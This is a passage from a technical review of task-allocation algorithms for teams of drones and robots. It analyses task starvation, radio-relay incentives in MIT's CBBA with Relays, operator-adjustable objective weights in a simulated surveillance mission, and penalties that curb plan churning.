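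The analysis assumes that requests remain valid until they are served, but many surveillance requests expire. If a unit wants to know whether a bridge is clear before it crosses at noon, a photograph taken that evening is useless, so a long but finite delay amounts to starvation. Smith and colleagues left expiring requests for future work.

### Tasks that got no robots by chance

A task can also go unserved even if its priority is not particularly low. *Analysis and control of agreement and disagreement opinion cascades* (Franci, Bizyaeva and colleagues, 2021) simulates 12 robots dividing themselves among three tasks with priorities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Each robot communicates with three others. Its preference for a task rises with the task's priority and falls with the number of those three robots that already prefer the task.

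Dividing the robots in proportion to priority would give the three tasks 3.6, 3.6 and 4.8 robots. Over 100 runs with small random differences at the start, the third task got the most robots on average. But in some runs the first or second task got none, which Franci and colleagues call clearly undesirable. They attribute this outcome to the starting conditions and to small differences between the robots.

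This is neglect in a single allocation, so it doesn't meet the definition of starvation. If the robots started again from new random conditions, the empty task would probably get some of them. The culvert, by contrast, is left out every time because the same comparison decides every plan.

Franci and colleagues then made the robots commit to tasks only when urgency was high enough, and let one robot sense a rise in the third task's urgency. When the rise was moderate and that robot had the most influential position in the network, the number of robots on each task varied much less between runs, which makes it less likely that a task gets no robots. When the rise was small, no robot took any task. When the rise was large and the sensing robot had the least influential position, too many robots took the third task. This fix therefore depends on choosing the right robot beforehand.

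### Ageing compared with floors

For the single culvert, ageing and a floor each lose 9 points by making the drone skip one 10-point task. Ageing has the advantage that nobody needs to know beforehand which task will be neglected, but the wait it allows depends on the other tasks' values. If 100-point tasks arrived every cycle instead, the culvert would need 198 cycles to match their value. Multiplying all the task values by ten would normally leave the plans unchanged, but if the ageing rate stayed at 0.5, the culvert's wait would grow from 18 cycles to 180. Neither change would affect a floor of one cycle in ten for low-priority tasks.

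The more serious objection to ageing concerns overload. Suppose a new 1-point task also arrives every cycle, so the drone can do only half the work. The next table shows the first 100 cycles. Points are counted at the tasks' original values, and ties go to the 10-point task.

| Rule | 10-point tasks done | 1-point tasks done | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ageing | 100 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Floor of one cycle in ten for 1-point tasks | 90 | 10 | 910 |
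| Every task gains 0.5 points per cycle | 59 | 41 | 631 |
| Only 1-point tasks gain 0.5 points per cycle | 19 | 81 | 271 |

When every task ages at the same rate, a 10-point task in effect has a head start of 18 cycles over a 1-point task. The drone therefore serves the 10-point tasks first while waits are shorter than 18 cycles. Once the backlog is longer than that, it alternates between the two kinds, and by the end of the 100 cycles a 10-point task has to wait 40 cycles. If only the 1-point tasks age, the result is worse, because from the twentieth cycle on there is always a 1-point task old enough to be chosen first, and the 10-point tasks starve. Stopping the ageing just below 10 points would prevent this, but the 1-point tasks would starve again.

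A floor limits the loss to an amount the commander can calculate in advance, here 9 points for each reserved cycle. It guarantees the low-priority class some service, but 90 of its 100 tasks still go undone. Floors can also conflict. If four tasks each have a floor of one vehicle and there are only three vehicles, no plan satisfies them all.

One way around such conflicts is to make the floor a target and add a penalty for missing it. *An Optimal Task Allocation Strategy for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Notomista, Mayya and colleagues, 2019) lets the user set the share of robots that should treat each task as their first priority. The planner minimises the robots' energy use and any shortfall in carrying out the tasks, plus a constant *C* times the squared gap between the actual and desired shares.

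Squaring the gap gives small tasks the weakest protection. Suppose two tasks should get 90 and 10 per cent of ten robots. Leaving the smaller task without a robot misses both targets by 0.1 and adds 0.02*C* to the total. If each task should get half of the robots, leaving one task without any adds 0.5*C*, which is 25 times as much. A *C* large enough to protect an equal split may therefore be far too small to keep one robot on a small task.

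Notomista and colleagues tested the method on ten real robots that had to survey an area and form a circle, with a target of half the robots for each task. Four robots were suited only to surveying, four only to forming the circle, and two to both. The two versatile robots took one task each, which met the target. But an equal split is the easy case, and the test included no small task that the planner might have dropped. Notomista and colleagues also proved that the robots are always carrying out at least one task, but this does not guarantee that every task is eventually carried out.

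Whether ageing makes sense depends on how a task's real value changes while it waits. A road that no drone has checked for a day is more likely to hide a mine than one checked an hour ago, so raising the patrol's value over time reflects a real need. A request to find a moving convoy loses value quickly, and ageing would eventually send a drone to look for vehicles that had already left. Refusing such a request immediately may be more useful than queuing it, because the unit that asked can still try to get the information another way.

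## Communication relays left unflown in MIT's planning experiments

The vehicles leave the drainage culvert unphotographed because the photograph is worth so little. A vehicle can also skip flying as a radio relay, even when the mission's most valuable task depends on it, because the benefit counts toward another vehicle's score.

Suppose two drones have to send live video to a base. Two tasks near the base are worth 30 points each. A third is worth 100 points but lies out of radio range, so one drone can do it only if the other hovers in between and relays the signal. In an auction, each drone bids according to the points it would earn itself, and relaying earns none. One drone therefore takes a near task. Without a relay the far task earns nothing, so the other drone takes the second near task, and the team scores 60 points instead of the 100 the commander would prefer.

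Raising the far task's value wouldn't make the planner assign a relay, because relaying would still score zero even if the task were worth 1,000 points. Removing the near tasks may not work either. If the planner deducts fuel use from the score, a drone with no other task scores more by staying on the ground than by flying to the relay position.

A planner that ignores radio range does even worse. It sends one drone to the far task and the other to a near one, for a planned total of 130 points. The video from the far task never arrives, so the real total is 30.

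The 100-point plan is better than the 60-point plan by the commander's own values. A central computer that compared whole plans and had data on which tasks need a relay would find it. The 60-point plan ranks first only when each drone's score leaves out what that drone makes possible for the other.

### How CBBA with Relays works

At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Choi, Ponda and colleagues (2011), in *Ensuring Network Connectivity for Decentralized Planning in Dynamic Environments*, extended the bundle algorithm to create relay tasks. They called the result CBBA with Relays. Two theses describe it in detail, Ponda's *Robust Distributed Planning Strategies for Autonomous Multi-Agent Teams* (2012) and Kopeikin's *Dynamic Mission Planning for Communication Control in Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Teams* (2012). The planner works in rounds:

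1. The drones run the ordinary auction, which gives each of them a list of tasks and start times.
2. Each drone predicts the radio network at the start of each of its own tasks. The shared bids show where the other drones will be working at that moment. The prediction leaves out drones that will be idle or in transit, because their plans may still change.
3. Each drone identifies which of its tasks could not get their data to the base.
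4. It creates relay tasks for them, each with a position, a time window and a value. If a task needs more relays than the team could supply, the planner rules it out.
5. The drones hold the auction again with the relay tasks included.
6. The planner deletes relay tasks that no drone took, and may drop the tasks that depended on them. The rounds continue until the assignment stops changing and needs no new relays.

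The planner drops tasks at random to avoid a stalemate when two drones have each won a far task and each needs the other as its relay. If both dropped their tasks at once, neither task would get done, because a drone can't bid again on a task it has dropped. Dropping them at random gives one drone a chance to keep its task while the other becomes free to relay. Ponda sets the probability of dropping a task in proportion to its bid, and says that valuable tasks therefore survive longer. One of these statements must be a mistake, because under that rule valuable tasks would be dropped sooner.

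### What a relay is worth

In Ponda's version, a relay's value is the bid on the task it supports, divided by the number of relays that task needs. Kopeikin extends this to relays that support several tasks:

$$v_r = K\sum_{j \in J_r} \frac{c_j}{N_j}$$

Here $J_r$ is the set of tasks that depend on relay *r*, $c_j$ is the expected reward for task *j*, $N_j$ is the number of relays that task *j* needs, and *K* is a scaling factor called the relay incentive. Kopeikin describes $N_j$ as the number of *other* relays, but a task with a single relay would then require dividing by zero, so the count presumably includes relay *r* itself, as in Ponda's rule.

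For example, suppose one relay is enough for a 60-point task, and that relay and two others together support a 90-point task. With *K* = 1, the shared relay is worth 60 + 30 = 90 points and the other two are worth 30 each. The three values add up to 150 points, the same as the total for the two tasks.

Ponda calls these values virtual scores because they affect only the bidding. Relaying adds nothing to the mission's total and uses fuel. A drone takes a relay task only if the task's virtual score exceeds the fuel needed to fly it, so with *K* = 1 the relays can't use more fuel than the tasks they support are worth. Ponda points out that this keeps the mission's total from going negative, at least if everything goes to plan. With *K* = 2, a drone could use 150 points of fuel to support a 100-point task.

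In the two-drone example, *K* = 1 makes the relay worth 100 points, far more than a near task worth 30. But the bidding also credits the same 100 points to the drone on the far task, so it counts the reward twice. Kopeikin's more careful condition is that a relay is worthwhile only if the reward it makes possible exceeds the cost of flying it, plus what the relaying drone gives up, plus what the drone on the far task could have earned elsewhere. The bidding accounts for the first two, but the formula doesn't subtract the third.

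The relay's marginal gain does subtract the points the other drone would earn without it. The other drone earns 100 points with a relay and 30 without one, so the relay adds 70. The relaying drone gives up a near task worth 30, so the team gains 40 points overall, going from 60 to 100. The next table shows what the team earns under different incentives if the near tasks are worth more. It ignores fuel.

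| Value of each near task | *K* = 0 | *K* = 0.5 | *K* = 1 | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 45 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 60 | 120 | 120 | 100 | 120 |

An incentive of 0.5 produces the best plan in every row, but it would not in every mission. Suppose there are three drones, three near tasks worth 30 points each, and a far task worth 100 points that needs two relays. With *K* = 0.5, each relay is worth 25 points, less than a near task, so the drones do the three near tasks and earn 90 points instead of 100.

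Even *K* = 1 can be too low for a chain of relays. Suppose one of the three drones could earn 55 points elsewhere and the other two only 10 each. Each relay is worth 50 points, so the first drone takes the other task, the chain is incomplete, and the team earns 75 points instead of 100. No single value of *K* is right for all missions, because a relay's marginal gain depends on what else the drones could do.

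### Varying the relay incentive from 0 to 4

Kopeikin tested the incentive in simulation, with six aircraft on 600-second missions. Every 60 seconds, 20 new tasks appeared at random places and the team replanned. A task's value rose with distance from the base, from 0 points at the base to 100 at the farthest point, and the team lost 0.1 points for each metre flown. He ran the same 30 scenarios at each setting of *K*.

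With no incentive to relay communications, the aircraft kept to low-value tasks near the base. They completed more tasks than at higher incentive settings because none of them was busy relaying, but the total value was lower. The experimenters chose this setting deliberately, so the result shows how the failure works but not how often it happens in practice.

The mission score was highest at *K* = 1. Between 1 and 2, the aircraft did tasks of even higher value, but fewer of them, and the score fell. Above 2, they dropped planned tasks whenever a relay task became available. But the planner had created those relays on the assumption that the aircraft would do the planned tasks. Once an aircraft dropped its task, the network prediction was wrong and the relay had no purpose, so the planner deleted it. The rules that prevent endless cycles then excluded more and more plans with relays. The team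 went back to doing many low-value tasks and scored much lower than at *K* = 1.

A supporting task should therefore be valued by what it enables, and a large bonus is not a safe substitute. In the first example, raising the patrol's weight from 7 to 100 did not increase its flying, and an excessive bonus for relays can even reduce relaying.

A setting of 1 worked best here but may not elsewhere. By design, tasks near the base were worth little, so an aircraft that relayed usually gave up little, and overvaluing relays did limited harm. If those tasks had been valuable, as in the last row of the table, a lower setting might well have been better.

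### Connected aircraft whose video didn't arrive

A relay can also fly as planned and still be of little use. The original planner treated two aircraft as linked by radio if they were within a fixed distance of each other, and as unlinked otherwise. In Kopeikin's simulations this distance was 30 per cent of the longest distance across the area, or about 160 metres.

What a link can carry, however, depends on how far apart the aircraft are. Its maximum capacity in bits per second is

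$$u = W\log_2(1+\gamma)$$

where *W* is the bandwidth and γ is the ratio of signal to noise, which falls with distance. Kopeikin set the data rate of each task's video equal to the capacity of a link at the maximum distance. A relay at that distance could therefore pass on one video stream, and a second would overload it. With his radio settings, halving the distance to 80 metres raises the capacity to nearly three streams. Supporting several far tasks through one chain can therefore take more relays, placed closer together.

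The routing method favours few hops, so with the same settings it would skip a relay halfway across an 80-metre gap and send the video directly.

Kopeikin compared planners on teams of two to ten aircraft. A task whose data got through half the time earned half its reward. With small teams, all the planners scored about the same. As the teams grew, those that planned only for connectivity attempted more tasks, and more valuable ones, than the network could carry. With ten aircraft, the network met their tasks' data needs 38.6 per cent of the time on average. Teams that also planned for data rates never averaged less than 98.4 per cent under the same routing method. The remaining failures came from aircraft in transit, which can change the data's route but are left out of the predictions.

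*Multi-UAV Network Control through Dynamic Task Allocation*, by Kopeikin, Ponda and colleagues, reports the same figures and explains that the planner chooses which tasks to reconnect first by ranking them by the total value reconnected per relay. A 50-point task that needs one relay comes before a 90-point task that needs three. This quick rule can miss the best combination, but checking them all would take too long during a mission. Even with the quick rule, a team of ten aircraft with more than 20 tasks needed an average of 47 rounds to settle on a plan.

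### Connectivity as a hard constraint

A simpler fix is to forbid any task whose data can't reach the base. In the two-drone example, this rules out the plan that is predicted to earn 130 points but actually earns 30, and it requires no incentive to tune. But the team still ends up with 60 points, because the rule removes the far task without rewarding either drone for relaying. In Ponda's simulations with six vehicles, this rule scored only slightly better than ignoring radio range.

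CBBA with Relays keeps this constraint, since its final plan can't include a task that the predicted network doesn't support. The incentive gives the drones a way to meet the constraint without dropping the task. So when the incentive was zero in Kopeikin's experiment, the drones behaved much as they would under the constraint alone.

The strictness of the constraint is a separate choice. When Kopeikin added random fading to the radio signals, he varied how likely a link had to be to carry the data. Scores peaked at a threshold of 80 per cent. At higher thresholds, the links were more reliable, but the aircraft did fewer and less valuable tasks.

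Ponda, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Real-time dynamic planning to maintain network connectivity*, tested the planner outdoors with three small aircraft and found that planning for relays improved on the ordinary auction. According to Ponda's thesis, the planner with relays scored more than twice as much as the version that only dropped unsupported tasks, while the ordinary auction had a negative final score. But tasks in the outer half of the area were worth 7.5 to 10 times as much as the others, to make relaying worthwhile, and each method flew only one ten-minute mission. The comparison shows that relays can help outdoors, but the size of the gain is a poor guide to other missions.

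The flights also revealed a problem that had not appeared in simulation. When tasks depended on each other, an aircraft that ran early or late could disrupt another's task. One aircraft reached its task early, finished early and moved on, which cut the link for another task that depended on it. The researchers then made aircraft wait for their planned start times. In later flights, headwinds delayed several aircraft. Tasks that should have been over were still sending data when others began, and the network overloaded three times. On another occasion, one aircraft arrived too late to do its task while a second was already relaying for it, so both wasted fuel. The radio network in these later flights was simulated, so they did not test how well the planner handles real radio links.

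### Reserving a drone for communication

These MIT results date from 2011 and 2012. A 2025 paper by Kiema, Piet-Lahanier and colleagues, *Hierarchical Coordination of UAVs for Dynamic Task Assignment in Large-Scale Traffic Surveillance*, avoids having to value relays by reserving one drone for communication. This drone assigns tasks to the drones watching the traffic and moves to stay in contact with them. It takes no traffic-watching tasks itself, so they can't displace its communication work.

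This amounts to a minimum of one vehicle. In the two-drone example, reserving one drone as a relay would earn the full 100 points. On a day with no far task, it would lower the score by 30 points, because only one drone could do the near tasks.

The reserved drone still has to divide its time among the others. Kiema and colleagues weight each of them by the square of the time since its last contact, so a drone out of contact for twice as long counts four times as much. This weighting is a form of ageing. When contact gets poor enough, the reserved drone heads for the weighted average of the others' positions.

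However, the average position can be out of radio range of the drones that need a relay. The simulated area is 1,500 metres across, and the radio range is 300 metres. If two drones 1,000 metres apart have been out of contact equally long, and the rest have only just reported, the formula places the reserved drone at the midpoint, 500 metres from each and out of range of both. Their weights then grow at the same rate, so the reserved drone moves no closer to either.

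## Search and tracking traded away in an experiment with adjustable weights

In the cases so far, designers set the weights before the mission, and the weights stayed fixed while the vehicles were moving. An obvious remedy is to let the operator change them during the mission. Researchers at MIT tried this after a planner with fixed weights frustrated about 35 per cent of the participants in an earlier experiment. One of them complained that the automation "doesn't have same priorities I do" (Clare, 2010, *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*).

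Clare and colleagues also describe the follow-up, in which one person supervised two unarmed aircraft, a boat and an armed aircraft, all simulated. The vehicles had to search an area for ten hidden targets, track the ones they found, and destroy the hostile ones when orders allowed it. The operator identified each target, approved every strike and could mark places to search. The planner assigned tasks to the vehicles.

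Some operators could also tell the planner which of five goals mattered: covering new area, carrying out the operator's own search tasks, tracking known targets, destroying hostile targets, or saving fuel. Selected goals had a weight of 1.0 and unselected goals 0.05, except that destroying targets had a weight of 0 when unselected, to keep the planner from planning strikes nobody had asked for. The researchers offered only these on-off choices because people who adjust a number tend to stay too close to its starting value.

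### What selecting coverage does to tracking

When an operator selected coverage alone, the vehicles ignored her search tasks and stopped actively tracking known targets. The designers intended this, since it freed vehicles to look for new targets. But an operator might still expect tracking to get a little attention with a weight of 0.05.

Some invented numbers show why it may get none. Suppose a vehicle can either add 10 per cent to the area covered or track one of four known targets. The tracking score is the share of known targets being tracked, so tracking one target adds 0.25 before weighting.

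| Goals selected | Score for more coverage | Score for tracking one target | The vehicle's job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.10 | 0.0125 | search |
| Tracking | 0.005 | 0.25 | track |
| Both | 0.10 | 0.25 | track |

With only coverage selected, searching scores eight times as much as tracking. If the operator selects both goals and three vehicles face the same choice, all three track targets, as if she had selected tracking alone. With coverage at 1.0, the vehicles switch from searching to tracking at a tracking weight of 0.4, but the interface offers only 0.05 and 1.0. A slider would let the operator find this threshold, but all three vehicles would still switch together. Requiring at least one vehicle to track would directly give her both searching and tracking.

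The plan can also change while the weights stay the same. Tracking is scored as the share of known targets being tracked, so each newly found target lowers the score for tracking any one of them. With both goals selected and eleven known targets, tracking one target would score 0.09, and the vehicle would go back to searching.

This may explain why three of Clare's 20 participants with adjustable weights complained that the planner favoured some goals over others, although the researchers had told them that all selected goals counted equally. Clare suspected a weakness in the planner, but equal weights would give the same impression if one vehicle can raise one goal by 0.25 and another by only 0.10.

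The real test bed was less extreme than the illustration. Its vehicles tracked most of the known targets most of the time, so one vehicle could evidently track several.

### Thirty operators under changing orders

The experiment had 30 participants, mostly students, only one of whom had military experience. Ten used a planner with fixed weights, ten could select one goal at a time, and ten could select any combination. Each flew two 20-minute missions. In the standard mission, the rules of engagement were always to track every target found and destroy the hostile ones. In the dynamic mission, the orders changed every five minutes.

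| Minute | Orders in the dynamic mission |
|---|---|
| 0 | Cover as much area as possible. Tracking is low priority. Destroy nothing. |
| 5 | Search the two southern quadrants. Second priority: track known targets. Destroy nothing. |
| 10 | Track all targets closely. Second priority: save fuel. Third: destroy hostile targets. |
| 15 | Destroy all hostile targets. |

For the first five minutes, the operator's orders are to put coverage ahead of known targets. At minute 5, she is ordered to create search tasks, which the vehicles will ignore if she leaves coverage selected. At minute 10, the same setting risks losing targets that she must not lose. So whether the plan is unintended depends on how quickly she changes the setting.

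The orders also ranked the goals, but neither interface let operators express a ranking. At minute 10, an operator limited to one goal had to reduce the weight on fuel to 0.05 and the weight on destruction to 0, while an operator who could select several had to give all three goals the same weight.

### Mission results

The averages come from Clare's thesis. The first figure in each pair is for the standard mission and the second for the dynamic one.

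| Measure | Fixed weights | One goal at a time | Several goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area covered (%) | 60.6 / 59.5 | 62.0 / 61.1 | 64.3 / 62.7 |
| Targets found (%) | 72 / 90 | 87 / 91 | 84 / 89 |
| Time targets were tracked (%) | 89.5 / 87.5 | 84.8 / 85.0 | 91.1 / 88.5 |
| Hostile targets destroyed | 2.7 / excluded | 3.5 / 3.2 | 3.4 / 3.9 |

None of these measures differed significantly between the three types of control, so chance could easily account for the gaps. Operators who could select only one goal tracked targets the least in both missions, as expected if selecting another goal drops tracking. But the difference is about five percentage points, and an experiment with ten people per group can't confirm or rule out an effect of that size. The planner was built to trade tracking away, but the experiment gives no firm evidence that operators lost much tracking as a result.

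Participants found 11 per cent more targets in the dynamic mission than in the standard one. Adjustable weights can't explain this, because most of the rise came from the group with fixed weights, which went from 72 to 90 per cent. The other two groups rose by only four or five points. Clare suggests that the changing orders may have reminded people of their goals, or that the dynamic mission's targets, which were in different places, were easier to find.

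The researchers also checked how well people followed the changing orders. In the first five minutes of the dynamic mission, operators who could select one goal found an average of 7.0 of the ten targets, compared with 5.8 for those with fixed weights and 5.9 for those who could select several goals. Clare and colleagues attribute the difference to a planner focused on the one goal the orders required. This is plausible, but the goal those operators could select was area coverage, and they did not cover significantly more area in that time. The groups also did not differ significantly in how well they tracked targets between minutes 10 and 15, when tracking was the top priority.

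Three operators destroyed a hostile target while the orders forbade it, and all three were in the group that could select only one goal at a time. The planner sent the armed aircraft to attack only if the operator had selected destruction, and the operator then had to approve the launch, so each of them presumably made two mistakes. Clare and colleagues consider the violations a serious drawback of that interface. If three violators were distributed at random among the 30 participants, they would all be in the same group about 9 per cent of the time, so the pattern may be due to chance.

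### Awareness and workload

Operators who could select several goals had better situational awareness, or knowledge of what was happening in the mission. The researchers measured this in two ways. The first was to ask operators questions in a chat window. In the dynamic mission, the group with several goals answered 95 per cent correctly, against 85 per cent for the group with one goal and 70 per cent for the group with fixed weights. These percentages are consistent with two questions per person, which would mean 19 right answers out of 20 in the best group and 14 in the worst. The second was to check whether operators correctly relabelled unknown targets after receiving intelligence about them. In the same mission, the average was 90 per cent with several goals, 77 per cent with one goal and 47 per cent with fixed weights.

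Adding the controls did not noticeably increase the workload. All groups were busy for roughly 40 to 45 per cent of the time, and their ratings of how busy they felt did not differ significantly. Nearly four minutes into the dynamic mission, operators with fixed weights took 22 seconds to answer a chat question, while both other groups took about 9. Near the end, the times were 11.5 seconds with fixed weights, 10.2 with one goal and 6.2 with several. The groups did not differ significantly in their responses to two prompts to create a search task.

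These findings are weaker than they look because the researchers ran about 36 statistical tests. At the usual 5 per cent level, about two would come out significant by chance. Clare calculates a stricter threshold to allow for this, and neither measure of awareness meets it. Operators' higher ratings of their own performance and confidence do meet it when several goals are compared with fixed weights. The faster replies to the first chat question would also meet it, though Clare does not list them.

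Another problem with the fixed-weight comparison is that the groups used different objective functions. The fixed-weight group used the test bed's original function, which rewarded assigning tasks according to their priority and penalised the time vehicles needed to switch between them. The other groups used the new function with five goals. Any difference could therefore come from the new function rather than the ability to adjust it. A fourth group, using the new function with fixed weights, would have separated the two effects.

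### Strikes that the orders forbade

The most convincing benefit of adjustable weights came from a flaw in the experiment. Strikes were forbidden for the first ten minutes of the dynamic mission, but operators with fixed weights could not enter this restriction into the planner, so they had to refuse its strike tasks one by one. The refuse button also changed the target's label from hostile to unknown. All ten operators pressed it at least once, and nine at least twice. Many failed to restore the label once strikes were allowed, so Clare excluded this group's strike results for that mission.

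This plan was clearly unintended. The planner correctly maximised a formula that always gave some value to destroying hostile targets, and every operator rejected the result. Because the other 20 participants could remove that goal from the formula, they refused only once in all their missions.

The fix worked because destruction had a weight of 0 when it was not selected. An unselected goal with a weight of 0.05 can still receive a vehicle if nothing better is available, which would be harmless for tracking but not for a forbidden strike. A weight of zero effectively caps the goal at no vehicles, so the operator has no trade-off to get wrong.

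The extra refusals may also have made the fixed-weight group look less attentive than it was. The first chat question came while these operators were having to refuse strikes, and pressing the refusal button created more targets labelled unknown.

### Forest's six planners

Clare and colleagues summarise an older experiment, run by Forest and colleagues with six people, in which fixed weights produced the best plans by the official measures. This result seems to count against human correction. Some of the interfaces had sliders for five factors. The instructions stressed two of these, target value and mission time. The other three were risk, distance and the share of available missiles used.

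If the fixed weights matched those instructions and the planner found the true optimum, participants could at best have matched its official score, and moving a slider towards risk or distance could have lowered theirs. Suppose one plan destroys targets worth 100 points with a 20 per cent chance of losing an aircraft, and another destroys targets worth 90 points with a 5 per cent chance. A planner that counts only value picks the first. A person who picks the second scores ten points lower but may well have made the better decision. Since the participants took risk into account, the official score was a poor test of whether their changes made sense.

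They also gave their highest rating to the interface with the most control. *Trust-based design of human-guided algorithms* (Thomer, 2007), the thesis that Clare and colleagues cite for these ratings, reports that a design meant to help users judge the planner significantly affected trust but improved the final plans only in some cases. Similarly, operators in the later experiment rated themselves more highly when they could select several goals, but they were no more satisfied with the planner's plans. People's liking for control is therefore weak evidence that they use it well.

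The conditions differed too. Forest's participants could spend up to 15 minutes on a plan, and each search by the planner took 20 to 30 seconds. In Clare's experiment the vehicles kept moving while the operator decided. People who could select only one goal changed it an average of 28.3 times per mission, or once every 42 seconds, while those who could select several made an average of 12.4 changes.

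Clare found that operators who adjusted the weights in a larger share of their replanning sessions tracked targets for less of the time. The thesis reports 0.00132 per cent less tracking for each extra percentage point of sessions, but its coefficient implies 0.132 percentage points, a hundred times as much. The group limited to one goal made changes in 67 per cent of its sessions, compared with 36 per cent for the group with several goals. At the corrected rate, the one-goal group would track about four points less, which is close to the actual gap between the groups. The result may therefore reflect the choice of interface rather than any harm from frequent adjustment.

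### What an operator can correct

Operators can adjust only the goals that are already in the formula. The researchers chose the five goals because these matched the measures used to judge participants. That favoured adjustable weights, but mission performance still did not improve significantly. If the mission had depended on something without a checkbox, such as keeping a radio relay in the air, operators could not have prioritised it with any combination of the five.

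An operator can also correct the plan directly instead of adjusting the weights. In a 2015 laboratory study with 40 participants, Ramchurn, Fischer and colleagues compared people who assigned search drones by hand with people who shared the job with a planner. Sharing reduced workload and gave better results when the drones' tasks had to change. This supports giving people a planner, but the study had no group in which the planner worked alone, so it can't show that people improve the planner's decisions.

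To make either kind of correction, the operator must notice what a plan leaves out. *Planning and Monitoring Multi-Job Type Swarm Search and Service Missions* proposes predicting the trade-offs between goals so that operators can learn them before committing vehicles. In the illustration with four known targets, such a prediction would show the operator that selecting coverage leaves all four untracked and that adding tracking stops the search.

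## Aircraft that keep swapping tasks in simulation and flight tests

Churning, like starvation, shows up only over a sequence of plans. Each plan can be optimal for the latest data, yet the vehicles finish nothing because a new plan arrives before they have carried out the last one. The objective function measures the value of a plan if the vehicles complete it, but has no term for the work they abandon when they switch tasks.

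### From measurement errors to switches

A drone can go to either of two targets, each with a true value of 10 points. At every update, a sensor measures both values, with independent errors spread evenly between −1 and +1. The planner ignores distance and picks the target with the higher measured value. Because the true values are equal, it is equally likely to pick either target each time. Ten plans give the drone nine chances to switch, so it switches 4.5 times on average and has a 1 in 512 chance of never switching.

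Suppose the job at either target takes ten updates and has to start again after an interruption. The drone then needs ten plans in a row that send it to the same target, which takes 1,023 updates on average, even though each plan is optimal according to the latest measurements. If the planner had kept to its first choice, the job would have taken ten updates.

A simple fix is to let the drone switch only if the other target looks better by more than a set amount, called the minimum gain. When the targets are equal, their measurements can differ by at most 2 points (11 against 9), so a minimum gain of 2 stops every switch caused by noise. It also delays the response to real changes, as the last two columns show.

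| Minimum gain | Switches in ten plans, equal targets | Updates needed to finish the ten-update job | Updates before moving to a target really worth 0.5 more | Updates before moving to a target really worth 1 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 1,023 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 20 | 3.6 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 32 | 8 |

With a minimum gain of 2, the drone switches at once to a target worth four points more, but it switches to a target worth one point more only when the errors happen to add more than another point in that target's favour. With a minimum gain of 1, some switches are caused by errors and the job takes twice as long, but the drone responds to the one-point improvement four times as fast. Which setting is better depends on how often the real values change and how harmful an interruption is.

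The arithmetic is simple because the errors have a maximum size. Bertuccelli and colleagues simulated normally distributed errors, which have no maximum, so an occasional large error would exceed any threshold.

Distance usually makes churning less severe than in this example. If the two targets are ten minutes away in opposite directions, and their values are discounted by a factor of 0.95 a minute, errors of one point can no longer reverse the choice after the drone has flown two minutes towards one of them. Even if the nearer target is measured at 9 and the farther one at 11, their discounted values are 5.97 and 5.94. But if both targets lie in roughly the same direction, flying towards one also brings the drone closer to the other, and the choice can keep reversing for most of the flight.

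A simulation by Bertuccelli and colleagues had two aircraft, three targets and noisy target values. One aircraft kept switching between all three targets until near the end of the mission, when it settled on the wrong one.

In a larger simulation, three aircraft followed constantly moving cars, with new flight paths every ten seconds. The aircraft's immediate plans still hardly churned. All the cars had the same value, so there were no errors in value, and the discount favoured the nearest car. Frequent replanning therefore does not always cause churning.

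### Limits and penalties on plan changes

In *Task Assignment Algorithms for Teams of UAVs in Dynamic Environments*, Alighanbari (2004) likens a planner that replans constantly to a fast feedback controller. Operations researchers usually solve an assignment problem once, with data they treat as fixed, but an aircraft planner solves it repeatedly as measurements come in, so measurement errors can make the plan unstable. Alighanbari describes two earlier proposals to lower a new plan's score for differing from the previous plan. Neither considered measurement noise, and both compared the new plan only with the one immediately before it.

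Alighanbari, Bertuccelli and How (2004) addressed this problem in *Filter-Embedded UAV Task Assignment Algorithms For Dynamic Environments*. They wanted the planner to replan at every update, so that it could react immediately to important changes, but to filter out changes caused by noise. Their method penalizes changes to the plan and bases the size of the penalty on how much the plan has changed recently.

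A simpler method would be to limit how much a new plan may differ from the last, but the effect depends heavily on the size of the problem. Two vehicles can choose two of four targets in six ways. If the planner may swap one target per update, it can reach four of the other five choices immediately and the fifth at the next update. Twenty vehicles can choose among 40 targets in about 138 billion ways, and the same limit allows the planner to reach 400 of them in one update. With one aircraft and two targets, only one switch is possible, so a limit either always allows it or always prevents it.

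A penalty based on recent changes avoids this problem. The penalty is small for the first switch, so the planner can respond quickly to new information, but large for switching straight back. It is hard to decide how long the penalty should last, because one tuned to fast noise can fail when the noise is slower.

Suppose, for example, that after a drone switches targets, switching again incurs a penalty of 5 points at the next update, and the penalty halves at each update after that. An error makes the two targets alternately look better by one point. If the advantage changes sides at every update, the penalty reduces the drone's switching from every update to every fifth one. If each target keeps its false advantage for ten updates, the penalty has fallen below 0.01 by the time the advantage changes sides, so the drone follows every reversal.

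Making the penalty last longer helps with the slow noise. If the penalty halves only every ten updates, the drone follows one in three reversals. But after any switch, the planner would ignore a real one-point improvement for more than 20 updates. No penalty of this kind can distinguish an error that persists for ten updates from a real change that lasts as long.

Slow noise does less harm when jobs are short. A drone that needs five updates to finish a job will usually finish before the measurements reverse, so the penalty should depend on the length of the jobs as well as how quickly the noise changes.

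### A bonus for keeping the same task

Five years later, Bertuccelli and colleagues adapted the idea to the bundle algorithm, in which vehicles bid for tasks. They turned the penalty for changing into a bonus for staying:

$$\max \sum_i \sum_j \left(c_{ij} + \Delta_{ij}\,x^{o}_{ij}\right)x_{ij}$$

Here $c_{ij}$ is the score of task *j* for vehicle *i*, $x^{o}_{ij}$ is 1 if that vehicle had the task in the previous plan, and $\Delta_{ij}$ is the bonus for keeping it. A bonus of 2 points for keeping a task has the same effect as a penalty of 2 points for dropping it. In the example with two equal targets, the bonus also has the same effect as a minimum gain of 2.

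The bonus form suits an auction because each vehicle can add it to its own bids without knowing the rest of the plan. It also preserves the condition that guarantees a conflict-free result. With the bonus, the aircraft in the three-target simulation settled on the right target. In another run, the assignments stopped changing by the fourth time step and ended in an optimal division of targets. The researchers chose these small cases because they are easy to illustrate, so the results show that the bonus can work but give little evidence of how often it would.

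The drawback is that a better-placed vehicle may lose the auction. If the current holder would earn 10 points for a task and another drone would earn 11, a bonus of 2 raises the holder's bid to 12, so the holder keeps the task and the team earns one point less. This is worthwhile only if the handover would have wasted more than one point in extra flying. A very large bonus would lock in the first plan, including any mistakes in it.

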